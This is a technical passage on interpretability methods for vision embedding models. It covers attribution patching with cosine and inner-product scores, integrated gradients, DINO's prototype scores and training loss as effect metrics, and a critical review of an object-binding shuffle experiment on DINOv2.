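Suppose the clean embedding is (4, 0) and the corrupted one is (3, 3). Patching the corrupted activation of component A into the clean run changes the embedding by (−1, 0), which shortens it without changing its direction. Patching component B changes the embedding by (0, 3), which changes its direction. The table compares attribution patching with real patches.

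| Score | Gradient taken in | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Real effect of A | Real effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to clean | Clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.200 |
| Inner product with clean | Clean run | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Cosine to clean | Corrupted run | +0.118 | +0.354 | +0.093 | +0.293 |
| Cosine to clean minus cosine to corrupted | Clean run | 0 | −0.530 | 0 | −0.483 |

The first row shows the problem, since B affects the cosine but its estimated effect is zero. In the second row, the estimates are exact, but they attribute the entire effect to A.

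The third row starts from the corrupted run and restores one component at a time, so the effects are positive. The gradient isn't zero at the corrupted run, and the estimates rank the components correctly, although they are too large. For squared distance, they would be exactly twice the real effects. Starting from the corrupted run also tests sufficiency instead of necessity.

Another remedy is integrated gradients, the averaging method behind EAP-IG. In the example, it gives −0.047 for A and −0.246 for B. These sum to −0.293, the change in the cosine when both are patched. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) blends the clean and corrupted inputs for this average and presents it as a way to use KL divergence. *SAGE* (2024) gives a formula that blends the activations instead, but uses a version that takes less compute, based only on the clean and corrupted runs. With a cosine score, the clean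 run contributes nothing to that version.

For language models, *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as an advantage that integrated gradients with KL divergence optimise the same quantity researchers usually use to judge the resulting circuit. However, as with Vi-CD, a circuit needs to be tested with a score that wasn't used to select it, such as classifier accuracy.

The last row of the table uses a contrasting target. The similarity to the clean embedding still has no gradient in the clean run, so the whole estimate comes from the similarity to the corrupted embedding. Likewise, if the metric subtracts the similarity to random images, a gradient taken in the clean run measures only movement towards or away from those images, even though the formula also includes the image itself. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison by using random masks and averaged gradients.

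Zhang and Wang's second-order correction is another option, because the curvature isn't zero even when the gradient is. It gives B an effect of −0.281 in the example, which is too large but has the right sign. However, Zhang and Wang save computation by correcting only components whose estimates look unreliable because the correction is large relative to the first-order estimate. When every first-order estimate is zero, this rule requires a separate correction for every component.

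### Comparing two views

The cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its mirror image usually has a nonzero gradient, because the two embeddings differ. The gradient with respect to one embedding, z, has size sin θ / |z|, where θ is the angle between the embeddings. At a cosine of 0.60, sin θ is 0.80, but at 0.98 it is 0.20. The gradient therefore shrinks as a model's embeddings become less sensitive to mirror reversal, and is zero if they are identical.

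Nishankar and colleagues also had to keep the credits from adding up to zero, which happens for a cosine to a class prototype when the gradient passes through the embedding's length. They treated the embeddings' lengths as constants when tracing the score back, which turns the cosine into an inner product divided by a constant. The same approach would produce a usable gradient when comparing an embedding with itself, but it would again give credit for lengthening the embedding.

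Ablating a left-right-sensitive component in both views raises the two-view score, even if the component is useful. A model that gave every image the same embedding would score a perfect 1. The score therefore measures how stable the embedding is between views, not how much information it contains. Comparing each view with other images as well would show whether the embeddings still distinguish one image from another.

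### What counts as an effect

A label-free score measures how the embedding moves, whether or not the movement is useful. Lin and colleagues criticised the first two scores for this. A pixel can raise a dog image's similarity to its own embedding by distinguishing the image from other dogs or from cats, but also from meaningless points that no real image produces.

Directions in which embeddings vary most can also dominate the score. Suppose embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 along a lighting direction and 1 along a direction that separates wolves from dogs. One component shifts embeddings by 2 along the lighting direction, and another shifts them by 1 along the wolf-dog direction. Measured by squared distance, their effects are 4 and 1, even though the first shift is only a fifth of a standard deviation and the second is a full one. Dividing the shift along each direction by that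 direction's standard deviation changes the effects to 0.04 and 1, but it also magnifies directions that hardly vary and may contain only noise.

Cosine scores also need a baseline, which is the similarity between unrelated images. If an ablation lowers an embedding's similarity to the original from 1 to 0.95, the embedding has moved halfway to an unrelated image in a model where the baseline is 0.90, but only 6% of the way where it is 0.10. Comparing raw cosine drops between models is therefore misleading. Even within one model, an ablation that shifts every embedding in the same way, as zeroing DINOv2's registers may do, looks damaging but may leave the images' nearest neighbours unchanged.

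### DINO's prototype scores

DINO's training objective is a more selective readout, because it rewards some differences between embeddings and discourages others. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained the model with a projection head on top of the CLS token. The head is a three-layer network whose result is scaled to length one and passed through a linear layer with K outputs. Each output is a scaled cosine similarity between the projected embedding and a learned vector. *DecoDINO* (2025), describing DINOv2, calls these outputs "prototype scores".

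These prototype vectors resemble the weight vectors of a class head, but they have no names and are learned in training rather than averaged from labelled images. A researcher could measure how a patch changes one prototype's score, or the difference between two prototypes' scores, and interpret each prototype from the images that score highest on it. The projection network is nonlinear, so the components' contributions would not add up as they do for a linear class head.

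During training, two copies of the model process different crops of an image. The student learns to match the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(teacher) = softmax((teacher scores − c) / τ_t)

P(student) = softmax(student scores / τ_s)

loss = −Σ P(teacher) · log P(student)

The sum runs over the K prototypes, and c is a running average of the teacher's scores. The student's temperature τ_s is 0.1, while the teacher's temperature τ_t rises from 0.04 to 0.07 early in training. Without precautions, the model could minimise the loss by giving every image the same output. Subtracting c stops one prototype from dominating, and the low teacher temperature keeps the probabilities from becoming uniform.

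Caron and colleagues' downstream tasks use the embedding from before the head. Scardecchia (2025) explains why in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*. Training pushes the model to ignore whatever differs between crops, which can remove useful information from a representation, and the embedding from before the head is meant to preserve more of it. A component could therefore matter to users of DINO but hardly affect the training loss. For example, training randomly alters the colours of each crop, so preserving exact colour does little to lower the loss, though a flower classifier might need it.

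### The training loss as an effect metric

To use the loss as an effect metric, a researcher can run the intact model as the teacher on one crop and the altered model as the student on another, then measure how much the intervention raises the loss. This measures the total effect without labels, but it requires a copy of the model that includes the projection head.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's scores is

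gradient = (P(student) − P(teacher)) / τ_s

This is zero only if the two distributions match, and they usually don't when the crops differ. If the researcher used the same image, the same temperature and no centring, the loss would differ from the KL divergence to the clean output only by a constant, and its gradient would be zero in the clean run.

Using the same image but keeping the training temperatures causes a less obvious problem, because the teacher's lower temperature makes its output differ from the student's even when their scores are identical. For example, if two prototypes score 0.5 and 0.4 and c is left out, the student gives the first a probability of 0.73 and the teacher gives it 0.81. The gradient then favours any component that increases the first prototype's lead. Comparing two crops introduces real differences between the outputs, but the temperature effect remains, so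 it is safer to measure the real change in loss as well.

The choice of crops also affects the score. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) divides the loss into terms that compare two large crops and terms that compare a large crop with a small one. Training commonly uses two large and eight small crops. The teacher processes only the large ones, and the loss compares each with the other nine crops. Sixteen of these 18 comparisons involve a small crop, so a component that helps recognise an object from a close-up could dominate the average. Reporting the two kinds of term separately would show whether it does.

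DINOv2 adds a loss on patch tokens, called iBOT. Some patches are hidden from the student, which must match the teacher's output at those positions. A change to a patch token affects the CLS loss only if attention carries it to the CLS token, but it can affect the patch loss directly. A component that matters for outlining objects might therefore have a larger effect on the patch loss.

### Shuffling the same-object signal

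Li and colleagues also used DINO's loss to score their earlier experiment, in which they shuffled the part of the layer 18 activations in DINOv2-Large that their same-object probe uses, and retrained the segmentation heads. They calculated the loss with the same pretrained network as both student and teacher. Segmentation scores are the average overlap between predicted and true regions, with regions defined by object category or by individual object.

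| Shuffled | Category overlap | Individual-object overlap | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| Half | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| All | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |

Shuffling everything made all three scores worse. The overlap fell by a fifth for individual objects and by a ninth for categories, and the loss rose by 9%. A partial shuffle caused 72% of the full rise in loss but only 54% of the full drop in overlap for individual objects.

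Li and colleagues conclude that representing which patches belong together serves the pretraining objective. The rise in loss is consistent with this, but they report no control that shuffles an equally large part of the activations that the probe doesn't read. Shuffling almost any information among patches might raise the loss. The projection head was also fixed, unlike the segmentation heads, so part of the rise may come from giving it unfamiliar activations. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the shuffle affected the teacher as well as the student. If it affected both, the loss measures how much two damaged outputs disagree, not how far the student has moved from the intact model.

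The calculation also left out two parts of DINOv2's objective, the patch loss and a smaller term that spreads embeddings apart. Omitting the patch loss is more serious because the intervention changes patch tokens.

In a second intervention, Li and colleagues used the true object outlines to strengthen the signal, replacing each patch's part of it with the average for its object. Overlap for individual objects rose to 37.02%, but category overlap fell slightly to 43.59%. Going only halfway to the average improved both, to 36.37% and 44.91%. The gain in object overlap is partly built in, because the intervention gives the segmentation head information about the correct outlines. Li and colleagues couldn't calculate the DINO loss for this test because small crops divide the image into different patches, so the object averages no longer apply.

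It is also unclear how much of the shuffled signal concerns individual objects. Li and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the probe separates this signal cleanly from a patch's other features. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* reports that the signal separates objects of the same class less reliably than objects of different classes, and weakens on large objects. Shuffling it across the whole image could therefore also destroy information about class and position. A useful control would shuffle it only among patches of the same object, which would keep the object's identity but scramble the rest. If the loss rose just as much, the original increase would not be evidence that DINO's objective depends on grouping patches into objects.
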